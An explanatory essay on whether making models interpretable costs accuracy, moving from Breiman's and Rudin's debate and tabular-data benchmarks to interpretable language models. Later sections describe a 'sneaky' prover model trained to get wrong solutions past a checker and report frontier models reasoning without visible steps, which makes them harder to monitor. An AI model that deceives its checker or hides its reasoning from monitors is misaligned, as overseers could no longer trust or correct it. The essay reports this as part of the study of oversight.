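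Breiman's main evidence compared two methods that he had helped to develop. A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of yes/no questions. Breiman once showed a room of Colorado judges a tree of what delayed criminal trials, in which one question separated out a district with longer delays. He later heard one judge tell another that this was no surprise. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. A random forest combines the votes of perhaps a hundred trees, each built with some randomness. Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, since people can't follow a hundred trees at once.

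The forest made fewer errors than the single tree on all ten of Breiman's datasets, but the margin varied widely. The forest misread 3.4 percent of letters and the tree 12.4 percent. On handwritten ZIP-code digits, the error rates were 6.2 and 17.1 percent. On diabetes records, they were 24.2 and 25.3 percent, so choosing the tree would have sacrificed little accuracy. Breiman still advised statisticians in general to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand why the model worked.

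The claim appeared again fifteen years later, in August 2016, when the US military's research agency invited proposals for a program on explainable AI. The call, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), described an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning as its example of an accurate method and decision trees as its example of an explainable one. At a briefing the next day, the program's manager, David Gunning, showed applicants a chart of this tension. In the chart, from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), he arranged about fifteen techniques by prediction accuracy and explainability. He marked it "notional", meaning that the points were not measurements.

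DARPA wanted to fund techniques that would be easier to explain and still perform well, so it was not using the chart to defend black boxes. It warned that AI systems would be less useful if they couldn't explain their decisions to their users. But because the chart has accuracy on one axis and explainability on the other, it is easy to mistake it for a finding and forget that it was called "notional".

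Cynthia Rudin, who had objected to separate explanations of black boxes, pointed out in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (2018) that the chart had no units and no data behind it. A chart like this also invites an unfair comparison between a tree algorithm from 1984 and a deep-learning model from 2018. And anyone can manufacture a trade-off by deleting parts of a good model. Rudin called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict. Her claim was mainly about structured data with meaningful features, where simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. That is narrower than the word "myth" suggests, and Breiman could still be right about letters and digits.

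### What a restriction does to the error

Statistical theory gives both sides something, because restricting a model's form has two opposite effects. Take a lender that wants to predict which borrowers will default. Some will default because of an illness or a divorce that no application form could have recorded, so even the best conceivable model makes errors. Call this unavoidable error $R^*$. Let $F$ be the set of all models of the form that the lender has chosen, and let $\hat f$ be the one that training picks. The error of the trained model is then

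$$R(\hat f) = R^* + \Bigl[\min_{f \in F} R(f) - R^*\Bigr] + \Bigl[R(\hat f) - \min_{f \in F} R(f)\Bigr].$$

The first bracket is the *approximation error*, which is how far the best model of that form falls short of the ideal. The second is the *estimation error*, which arises because the lender has a limited number of records, and training on them usually doesn't produce the best model in the set.

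Suppose the lender now insists on a readable form, which shrinks $F$ to a subset of the original set. This can never lower the best attainable error, because the original set already contains every model in the subset. To this extent, the black box argument is undisputed mathematics. But the lender never gets the best attainable model. A flexible form has many more ways to fit chance patterns in a particular thousand borrowers, so its estimation error is usually larger.

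This example uses invented figures, in percentage points above the unavoidable error. It assumes estimation error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so a hundred times as many records cut it to a tenth.

| Records | Model | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Flexible | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 1,000 | Readable | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 100,000 | Flexible | 2 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
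| 100,000 | Readable | 4 | 0.2 | 4.2 |

With 1,000 records, the lender gains two points by choosing the readable model, but with 100,000 it loses 1.6 points. The two models tie at 4,000 records, where each is 5 points above the minimum. So two analysts could test the same two methods on the same kind of problem and reach opposite conclusions about whether there is a trade-off, only because one had more data.

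An experiment on DNA shows the same pattern, in which a constraint helped most when data were scarce and did harm when it was false. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, trained a neural network to find the boundaries of the stretches that a cell cuts out when it makes a protein. They then trained it again with rules from human experts built in. When the network learned from 70 percent of the 3,190 sequences, the rules raised its accuracy only from 94.37 to 94.65 percent. When it learned from 30 percent, they raised it from 91.62 to 93.04 percent. Wrong rules lowered accuracy to 92.42 percent even with the larger training set. Nobody could read the network even with the rules built in, so the experiment did not test interpretable models.

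Whether a constraint is false depends on its exact form, and people have often tested very crude ones. In a linear model, each extra year of age must change the predicted risk by the same amount. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, remarks that no health or criminal-justice model should treat age this way. The risk of reoffending, for instance, falls with age and then levels off. A generalized additive model (GAM) can learn that shape, because it adds up one curve per input:

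$$\text{score} = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p).$$

A person can print the curves and read off what each input contributes. Rudin thinks Breiman saw a dilemma partly because he took "simple" to mean either a linear model or a tree built by CART, his own 1984 algorithm. CART picks its questions by rules of thumb and doesn't search for the best tree overall. Modern algorithms can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, which a computer of the 1980s could not have done. Rudin's criticism is fair, because the B grade Breiman gave to trees partly reflected the limitations of CART.

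Still, a GAM misses interactions between inputs unless someone adds them. Suppose a model uses the donor's and recipient's blood groups to judge whether a transfusion is safe, and the data contain only groups A and B. A to A and B to B are safe, while A to B and B to A are dangerous. If the model adds a number for the donor to a number for the recipient, the scores of the two safe combinations have the same sum as the scores of the two dangerous ones, whatever curves it uses. It therefore can't rank both safe combinations above both dangerous ones. An analyst who knows some medicine can fix this in a minute by adding a column that records whether the groups match. But the analyst has to know which column to add, and an unfamiliar dataset with two hundred columns has 19,900 pairs to consider.

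### Why a good simple model often exists

Breiman also noticed that different models of the same data often have almost the same error, an observation Rudin later used to argue against him. An analyst who wants an equation that uses five of 30 variables has about 140,000 sets of five to choose from, and many typically do nearly as well as the best. Breiman sketched three such equations with errors within 1 percent of each other, and only one variable appeared in more than one of them. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starts and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal error. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses agree on the facts of a crime but tell very different stories about it.

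The Rashomon set is the set of all models of a given kind that predict about equally well on the same data. If $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$ and $\theta$ is the largest difference that the analyst is willing to ignore, it is

$$\{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f_{\text{best}}) + \theta \,\}.$$

Breiman took the effect as a reason not to trust any single equation as a description of nature. Rudin and several colleagues saw that it is also a reason to hope for a readable model, because a large set of good models may well include a simple one.

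1. The outcomes are noisy. Two borrowers with identical records can turn out differently.
2. Noise makes complex models do badly on new cases, since they have learned accidents. The analyst notices this in testing and moves to a less complex class of models.
3. Within that class, a larger share of the models now have about the same error, so the Rashomon set is large.
4. A large enough set contains whole neighborhoods, each consisting of a good model and everything close to it.
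5. Simple functions can approximate complex ones, so a neighborhood is likely to contain a simple function. Because it lies in the set, it predicts about as well as the rest.

Noise in the outcomes can make a simple model look almost as accurate as the true curve. Suppose the true average outcome is $x^3$, with $x$ spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$. The closest straight line is $0.6x$, and the squared gap between the line and the curve averages about 0.023. If individual outcomes scatter around the average with a variance of 1, the mean squared error is 1 for the curve and about 1.023 for the line. An analyst would need several hundred test cases to tell them apart with any confidence. Without the scatter, the curve would have no error, and even a few test cases would show that the line is wrong.

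The argument is a very good reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that the analyst will find one. A simpler model may also still be unreadable. A polynomial of degree three in fifty variables is simpler than one of degree four, but nobody can follow either. The tolerance $\theta$ also permits some loss of accuracy. If an agency ignores differences of one percentage point, its simple model may make 10,000 more errors in every million decisions, which the agency may or may not consider "about equally good".

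Rudin accepts that the argument doesn't apply to every kind of data. A picture of a chair always contains a chair, so the right answer is not random once the picture is given. Rudin calls such problems non-noisy and counts language among them. Rudin agrees that enormously complex networks dominate work on images and language, but says they "haven't made a dent" on noisy problems. Breiman's own figures fit this division fairly well. The forest barely beat the tree at predicting diabetes from eight measurements, which leave a lot of doubt about who has the disease, but the tree made more than three times as many errors as the forest on images of letters, where there is very little doubt.

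The division is less clean for language. Language models get most of their training from predicting the next word in a text. Nobody can know for certain what that word will be, so the problem is noisy by Rudin's definition, yet huge networks are far better at it than any model a person could read. The assumption in the fifth step probably fails here, because no simple function comes close to the complex one. So noise alone does not ensure that a simple model will predict as well. Noise also depends on what data has been recorded. Reoffending looks very random when a model uses only a person's age and criminal record. If a court also had employment and treatment histories, some of that randomness might turn into a pattern, possibly a complicated one.

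### What happens when people run the comparison

One of the best early comparisons was published alongside Breiman's paper, in a comment on it by Bruce Hoadley. He worked at Fair, Isaac, a credit-scoring company that had built scorecards since the 1960s. A scorecard works like the bank's points system described earlier, and Hoadley noted that statisticians would call it a GAM. He tried versions with 27 to 36 characteristics, and all performed equally well on the test data. He kept the smallest, which had 162 weights, and named it the Fat Scorecard. He tried hard to improve it by adding interactions but couldn't. A colleague had earlier trained a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data, and the scorecard slightly outperformed it.

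Breiman replied that Fair, Isaac's method was an exception. He described a money manager who used large neural networks to predict stocks and kept his clients happy by showing them simple trees fitted to the networks' outputs. Breiman thought accuracy came first in both credit rating and stock prediction, and that interpretability was a secondary goal that "can be finessed". Rudin thinks Hoadley was describing the norm, and cites later experiments on newer credit data that had the same result. But Hoadley himself said he couldn't claim that the method would work on every dataset.

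His example also shows that a model people can follow may take more expert work to build, even when it predicts just as well. The company's engineers turned raw bills and payments into characteristics such as the number of times in six months that a customer had been more than two months late. That took decades of experience. A neural network is supposed to find such patterns without experts designing them, so a firm with good data and no experts might see an accuracy gap that Fair, Isaac did not. The model's 162 weights are also a lot to read, even if a clerk can check any one customer's score by hand.

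Rudin had a similar experience in a project to predict manhole fires and explosions on New York City's electrical grid. The records included dispatchers' typed notes and details of cables from the nineteenth century. With the data held fixed, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. Complex methods did not improve on logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. The engineers understood the simple models well enough to point out problems in the data, and correcting those problems improved the predictions more than the choice of algorithm did.

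Rudin's most quoted example comes from criminal justice. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending, can draw on more than 130 factors. A machine-learning method called CORELS produced a short list of rules that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and anyone with more than three prior offenses. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rules and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and false alarms.

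However, this comparison is weaker evidence about complexity than it looks. By Rudin's own account, experts designed COMPAS without any standard machine-learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that people could follow the formula if the company published it. So the rules predicted about as well as a formula that was secret rather than complex. Rudin also cites studies in which standard and interpretable machine-learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well, and these support the claim better.

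In all these cases somebody decided in advance which models counted as readable. Andrew Bell and colleagues tested whether such models are in fact easier to understand, in a 2022 study of public policy problems that Garouani and colleagues summarize. They asked people to anticipate a model's output, identify the features that mattered most, and say how well they felt they understood the model. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. But the supposedly interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain than the black boxes, and telling people more about a model did not necessarily help. These findings complicate the case for both sides. An organization could give up a point of accuracy for a GAM and then find that its staff understand the curves no better than they understood a summary of the black box.

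Transparent models did worse in a 2011 study of drug research, in which Ulf Johansson and colleagues compared methods on 16 biological and pharmaceutical classification tasks. As Garouani and colleagues report, random forests beat the best transparent method, an algorithm called Chipper, by an average of less than 5 percent in accuracy and less than 0.1 in AUC. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen toxic compound a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Garouani and colleagues call the difference a limited penalty, but whether it is limited depends on the use, since a gap close to 0.1 would put about ten more pairs in every hundred in the wrong order. The study used the kinds of transparent methods available in 2011, such as decision trees and lists of rules, and a modern GAM might have done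 better.

### Comparisons across many datasets

A single task can favor either side by luck, so studies that cover many datasets are more informative. In an early one, the statistician David Hand found that simple models often reached more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones across a standard public collection, according to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020). People cite this in favor of simple models, but it also measures how far they fall short. In the earlier tumor scan example, the interpretable model reaches about 95 percent of the black box's performance and still misses five more tumors in every hundred.

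Modern generalised additive models (GAMs) have narrowed the gap in predictive performance. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven other common methods on twenty tabular datasets and concluded that there was no strict trade-off. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed 143 papers that had tried both GAMs and neural networks on real data, covering 430 datasets. Neither was consistently better. Neural networks tended to win on larger datasets and on those with more columns, but their advantage shrank over the years.

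This is roughly what the error decomposition predicts, since more records reduce the estimation error that limits flexible models, and more columns allow more interactions. The narrowing of the gap over time is harder to explain. GAMs may have improved, or researchers may have become more careful about tuning the simpler method before reporting that the newer one performed better.

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) compared four kinds of black box with a GAM and a linear model on eight classification datasets. The black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for the GAM and 0.883 for the linear model. Moving from straight lines to curves therefore closed half the gap between the linear model and the black boxes, and Selbæk and Hammer attribute the rest to interactions. In a thousand pairs of cases, the GAM would put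 about 17 more in the wrong order than a typical black box.

They also built predictors by adding up post-hoc explanations of the black boxes. The best of these, made from SHAP values, reached 0.895. An explanation with one curve per feature doesn't show the interactions that gave the black box its lead, so someone reading it might as well be looking at a GAM. The black box still uses those interactions to predict, so its accuracy is real.

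The possible gap may be larger than 0.017. The 0.917 is an average over four methods, and an organization would normally use the best one for its task. All eight datasets are also small, with 270 to 5,404 records, and a restricted model should do well on small datasets. Two of them, on breast cancer and diabetes, were also in Breiman's 2001 comparison. Researchers keep reusing the same convenient public data, while a large bank may have millions of records.

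Another approach is to make the neural network itself readable. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a network for tabular data that uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool popularized by language-model researchers for separating the concepts in a network. Its developers compared it with a random forest, an ordinary neural network and XGBoost, a widely used program that builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They scored the models by macro F1, which combines the share of each class's cases that a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class. XNNTab scored 0.001 higher than the best black box on one of the seven datasets, 0.004 to 0.020 lower on five, and 0.064 lower on the other.

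The same results show that testing only one readable model can be misleading. On the dataset where XNNTab scored 0.955 and XGBoost 0.974, logistic regression scored 0.358, but a single decision tree scored 0.932. Someone who had tried only logistic regression would have reported that readable models predict far worse, even though a decision tree would have avoided most of the loss.

Choosing the right readable model in advance is hard, however. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, with more than 700,000 training runs. When the task was to predict a quantity, two methods did best fairly consistently: the explainable boosting machine, which is a kind of GAM, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. When the task was to sort cases into two classes, no stable ranking emerged, and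 the measurable properties of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would win, so an analyst has to try several. Methods that searched for especially compact models also needed much more computing time to train, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax". The study did not include black boxes, so it can't settle how large the accuracy gap is between them and readable models.

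Researchers can also measure the kind of curve that DARPA only sketched. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) describes a search for models that are accurate but use few features, few interactions and few effects that change direction. One example was predicting high-ozone days from 72 measurements. Breiman had tried to predict ozone in the 1970s from more than 450 weather variables and failed, with far too many false alarms.

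A model that used one measurement had an AUC of 0.802, and one with three measurements and no interactions had an AUC of 0.841. The most accurate model that the search listed, at 0.878, used five measurements, no interactions and only one effect that changed direction. A model with sixteen measurements and some interactions scored 0.873. Accuracy rose with complexity at first, as in DARPA's chart, but stopped rising while the model was still small enough to draw on one page. The best model's AUC was close to that of a version of XGBoost tuned for accuracy alone. On this task, an agency could limit itself to five measurements and lose very little accuracy, though it would lose a great deal with only one.

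### Have pretrained models reopened the gap?

Most of these studies compared readable models with black boxes trained from scratch on each new dataset. TabPFN, the network in which Gupta and colleagues found traces of intermediate calculations, is instead trained once, on a huge number of artificial tables. It can then make predictions on a user's new table without changing its weights.

This challenges the advantage of readable models on small datasets, where they are strongest. That advantage comes from low estimation error, but a network already trained on a vast range of tables needs less data to find the pattern in a new one. In the invented example with 1,000 records, the flexible model's total error was 8 points, 6 of them from estimation, and the readable model's total was 6. If earlier training cut the flexible model's estimation error to 1.5 points, its total would fall to 3.5,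 and it would predict better than the readable model on small data as well.

There is good evidence that something like this has happened. Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in January 2025 that, on classification datasets of up to 10,000 rows, the pretrained model TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours. None of Selbæk and Hammer's four black boxes was a pretrained model, which is another reason to suspect that their gap of 0.017 is too small.

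TabArena, a continually updated benchmark for tabular data, allows a more direct comparison because it includes the explainable boosting machine. In its first results, in 2025, the leading boosted trees and neural networks ranked above that model. But TabArena's main ranking uses Elo ratings, which depend on which method wins each comparison, not by how much. A method that won every comparison by 0.001 in AUC would get the same rating as one that won every comparison by 0.1. To know how much worse a readable model would predict, a bank needs the size of the difference on data like its own.

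Pretraining can't reduce the unavoidable error, so on a truly noisy problem even a perfect successor to TabPFN would have little room to improve on a good GAM. But nobody can observe the unavoidable error directly. When several methods all stop at the same accuracy, as they did on New York's manholes, they may have reached the limit of the data or only their own limit. If a pretrained model then does clearly better on the same records, some of what looked like noise was a pattern, and the readable model was less accurate than the data allowed, though nobody had been able to tell.

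## What does it cost to make a language model easier to explain?

The claim that making a model explainable worsens its performance is strongest for language, where even Rudin agrees that enormous networks dominate. Nobody has built a capable language model that a person can follow the way a clerk follows a scorecard, so researchers can't repeat the comparisons they made on tabular data. But they can make part of a language model readable and measure how much performance it loses or how much more computing it needs. Results so far range from almost no effect to a thousandfold increase in computing.

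### Removing most of the connections

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network in which a unit usually takes input from thousands of others, too many for a person to trace. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes small transformers trained so that most of their weights are exactly zero. A weight of zero is a missing connection, so these models have fewer connections to explain.

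The training program adjusts the weights as usual and then deletes the weakest ones. In simplified form, each step is

$$W \leftarrow T_k\!\left(W - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}\right),$$

where $W$ is a table of weights, the part in brackets is the ordinary training step, and $T_k$ keeps the $k$ weights farthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. At first $k$ covers the whole table. It then shrinks gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models about one weight in a thousand survives, so a unit that would ordinarily have 4,000 inputs is left with about four.

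The models learned to predict Python code, and the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks to test them. In one, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task with the rest frozen at its average activity. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

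The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. Early in the network, one unit detects a quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, a component locates the opening mark and copies its type to the position where the closing mark belongs. When the researchers disabled the few units in their circuits and left the rest of the network alone, the model did much worse on the tasks.

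Another circuit let the researchers predict a mistake. In Python, a list inside another list may have to end with two closing brackets instead of one. The model estimated how deeply nested a list was by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. This average falls as the text gets longer, so the researchers expected the model to get the brackets wrong on long lists, and it did. Ordinary transformers of similar ability made the same mistake. By the standard suggested earlier, this is a very good explanation because it helped people predict what the model would do.

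A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of comparable ability, both to train and to run. At that rate, a company that spends \$100 million to train an ordinary model would need \$10 billion to \$100 billion for a sparse one, and each answer would also cost 100 to 1,000 times as much. Part of the reason is that graphics processors get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and they can't easily skip zeros scattered through a block. Gao and colleagues see plenty of room for better software and training methods, but they think sparse models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary ones. They call it infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model this way.

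Deleting more weights from a model of a fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of remaining weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because training has more places to put the same number of connections. However, the researchers found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of remaining weights, a tiny fraction of what a large language model has.

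The explanations also take labor. The researchers worked out three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day, even for a task as basic as matching quotation marks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* suggests a way to automate some of this work. The 2026 study examined surviving weights one at a time in several models, including one of OpenAI's coding models, and found individual explanations for a substantial fraction of them. The same was not true of ordinary models.

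A company could avoid the loss of performance by keeping its ordinary model and training a sparse one to imitate it. Gao and colleagues tried this on a small scale, using extra layers to translate between the two models' activity. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to use the other type. A test on a different task had a weaker effect. The company would have to pay for the second model, which would match the first only approximately. Gao and colleagues suggest that this approach could be affordable for a narrow but important set of behaviors, such as deception.

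### Sending predictions through named concepts

A less drastic approach leaves most of the network unchanged and makes the last part of the calculation readable. In a concept bottleneck model, a design from 2020, the network first scores a list of named concepts and then computes its answer from those scores alone. A model that grades knee X-rays, for example, might score bone spurs and the width of the joint before it gives a grade. If the model reports a bone spur that isn't there, a doctor can see the error, correct the score, and get a new grade.

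The list of predefined concepts may be incomplete. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that these models often lose accuracy because the bottleneck discards information that the concepts don't capture. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) also says that concepts are rarely sufficient for the task. Language is an extreme case because a complete list would have to cover everything people write about. Some designers instead let the network invent its own limited vocabulary of internal symbols, so people don't have to do the labeling, but according to the survey the results come from relatively small models and few tasks. *From Found to Designed* (2026), which argues that concepts should be a basic design choice like attention or memory, notes that researchers have only recently begun to build concepts into the core of large language models.

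The largest attempt described in these works is Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs with about eight billion parameters (weights). *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it. No suitable list of concepts existed, so the researchers extracted 33,732 concepts from millions of documents. They then trained a program to label more than a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with these concepts. The language model learned to detect them, along with about 100,000 unnamed concepts that it developed on its own.

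Before Steerling-8B produces a token $y$, it gives each candidate a score, which is an exact sum of three parts:

$$s_y = k_y + u_y + r_y.$$

The named concepts contribute $k_y$, the unnamed ones contribute $u_y$, and $r_y$ is the remainder. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can contribute to any one score. Someone who wants to know why the model wrote "court" can therefore read off how much each concept added to that word's score, without a separate method like LIME.

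Madsen and colleagues measure the readable share of a prediction as

$$\frac{|k_y| + |u_y|}{|k_y| + |u_y| + |r_y|},$$

and the average for Steerling-8B was 0.876 before it learned to follow instructions and 0.893 afterward. These figures are less impressive than they look, because they count the unnamed concepts as readable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "court" gets 6.0 points from named concepts, 1.8 from unnamed ones and 1.1 from the remainder. The share is $7.8/8.9$, or 0.876. If the named concepts gave only 2.0 points and the unnamed ones 5.8, the share would be exactly the same, but a reader would understand much less.

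The sum also explains only the final step. It can show that a concept like "legal procedure" raised the score for "court", but not why the model detected legal procedure, which depends on the billions of weights before the concept layer. The concepts' names are also approximate. Another language model rated how well the words each concept promoted most strongly fitted its name, and the average was about 3.8 out of 5. *The Standard Interpretable Model* points out that such designs learn the meanings from labeled examples, so training encourages concepts to match their names but the architecture doesn't guarantee it.

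Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B performs within about 10 percent of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. The table gives average scores, in percent, before and after the models learned to follow instructions. The two columns come from different sets of tests, so scores can't be compared across them.

| Model | Before (seven tests) | After (six tests) |
|---|---|---|
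| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The 10 percent figure roughly matches the first column, where the other models average 57.8. In the second column, which is more relevant for anyone who wants a chatbot, the other models average 45.4 and Steerling-8B scores about 26 percent lower.

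Neither gap isolates the effect of making a model easier to explain. Steerling-8B also had less computing power and different training data, and it fills in blanks within blocks of text instead of writing strictly from left to right. The ordinary models in the first column differ from one another by as much as 19 points, though none has a concept layer. The computing figure also leaves out the work of labeling a trillion tokens.

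Madsen and colleagues ran a fairer test on smaller models, training the same network with and without the concept layer. They concluded that the layer imposes a small penalty that doesn't change with scale. Their fitted curves don't quite establish this. For networks that write from left to right, as most chatbots do, the error fell in proportion to $C^{-0.060}$ without concepts and $C^{-0.070}$ with them, where $C$ is the amount of computing. If these curves are taken literally, the concept models would gain about 7 percent on the ordinary ones with every thousandfold increase in computing, and would eventually overtake them.

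Madsen and colleagues don't claim this. They attribute the steeper curve to their smallest models, which performed unusually badly because the concept layer took up most of their parameters. That layer accounts for about 89 percent of the parameters in a model whose network has 10 million, but only about 4 percent in Steerling-8B. The explanation is sensible, but it means the fitted curves can't show precisely how much performance larger models lose by being easier to explain. The largest budget in these tests was also about 250 times smaller than Steerling-8B's, and frontier models use far more than Steerling-8B did.

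Two of the company's smaller experiments are more informative, because each changed one thing. In the first, the researchers removed the unexplained remainder $r_y$ from a model with about a billion parameters, so that every prediction had to go through the concepts. The model lost so much ability that they put the remainder back. In the second, they trained the eight-billion-parameter model to respond when someone turns a concept up. Its scores on five standard tests changed by between −1.6 and +1.4 points, with no overall decline.

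The adjustments are not necessarily useful. Before this training, the researchers compared turning up a concept with describing it in the prompt. Turning it up put more of the concept into the text but made the writing worse, and the prompt did better on a score that combined the two. Later training brought the adjustments to about the prompt's level. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Steerling-8B alongside an ordinary model and concluded that such methods cannot correct a language model's errors even when its internal representations are nearly perfect. A buyer who accepts lower scores in return for readable concepts should check that someone can use them.

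### Making the working easy to check

A person may not need to see inside a model if its answer comes with working they can check. Language models often do better on hard problems when they first write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. In 2024, OpenAI researchers measured how much performance models lose when they keep that text clear.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to grade-school math problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and stranger, and became largely unintelligible later in training. The researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was right. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on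 the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

The researchers then added a second model, much smaller than the first, to act as a checker. Training alternated between the two.

1. The small model practiced telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The large model practiced two roles. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the small model found convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earned a reward for convincing solutions that were wrong.
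3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, went into the small model's next round of practice, so the same tricks stopped working.

By the end, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those the model had written before this training. But the model gained only half as much accuracy as it did when trained only to give correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its accuracy at about 60 percent after this training and 80 percent after training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues called the difference a legibility tax.

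Twenty points is a large loss, but Kirchner and colleagues warned that their measurement might overstate it because they had made one text serve as both the model's working and its justification to the reader. People usually separate the two, as when a mathematician works in rough notes and then writes a clean proof.

Kim and Lee trained one model, the solver, only to get the right answer, and a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solution in a form that a small model could check. The solver scored 57.0 percent on 1,024 math problems and the translator scored 56.9, a difference of about one problem. A single model trained for both goals scored only 22.3 percent. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this model had no room to reason before it wrote its proof, which may have been another main cause of its low score. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates the benefit of separating the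 two jobs.

The method therefore lost almost no accuracy, and otherwise required only the extra computing for a second model and a second text. However, the models were small and already old in 2026, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to follow. They also counted a translation as faithful if it reached the same final answer as the solver, so the steps in between could be completely different. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to check the answer, but an engineer who wants to know how the solver works would learn very little, just as nobody could have learned how Claude added from its own account of the sum.

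### Reasoning that never reaches the page

For a while, readable reasoning seemed to make language models both better at solving problems and easier to explain. A model often couldn't solve a hard problem in one go but could solve it by writing out the steps, so the text that improved the answer also showed people some of the reasoning behind it. This double benefit depends on the model needing to write the steps down.

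That need is shrinking. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An earlier report from the institute, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), drew on 25 interviews with experts to examine how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing the steps down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. If so, developers can't preserve readable reasoning just by avoiding one harmful training technique, because the same progress that makes models better in general also lets them reason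 without writing.

Readable reasoning also becomes harder to justify financially when a model can do nearly as well without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an older model solves 30 percent of a set of problems when it answers at once and 80 percent when it first writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning. Its developer will gladly pay for those tokens. A newer model solves 88 percent at once and 90 percent with the same amount of reasoning. Its developer would be paying for 5,000 tokens to gain two points, and the main benefit would be that someone could read the reasoning. Competition would push the developer to shorten it.

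Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that a smaller model that reasons at length can perform as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, and that readers can learn more from its reasoning about what it is doing. The smaller model uses more computing overall to reach the same result. This works only if a smaller model can reach the required level at all, so it is least likely to help with a company's most capable model.

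A translator like Kim and Lee's doesn't solve the problem either. It could write clear steps for an answer that the solver had reached without showing its reasoning, but those steps would be a justification written afterward, which is what Norvig distrusted. The UK institute says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

### What a higher price buys

These losses are measured in different units, but they tend to grow with the amount of the model's own calculation that people want to read. Kim and Lee's translator reveals none of that calculation, and using it means getting about one more problem in a thousand wrong. Steerling-8B's concept layer exposes the last step, apart from a remainder. Nobody has yet established how much is lost by adding it, but the loss doesn't seem ruinous. Gao and colleagues can follow a simple task connection by connection, but their method needs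 at least a hundred times as much computing.

As of early December 2026, no published method produces a frontier language model that people can read all the way through, however much a developer spends. The second step of the black box argument is therefore correct about fully readable models, and it may stay correct for a long time. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description. But a customer who asks for an "explainable" language model may only want working that they can check, and on the math problems where researchers have measured the effect, the model lost almost no accuracy by providing it.

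## Does explanation slow development or speed it up?

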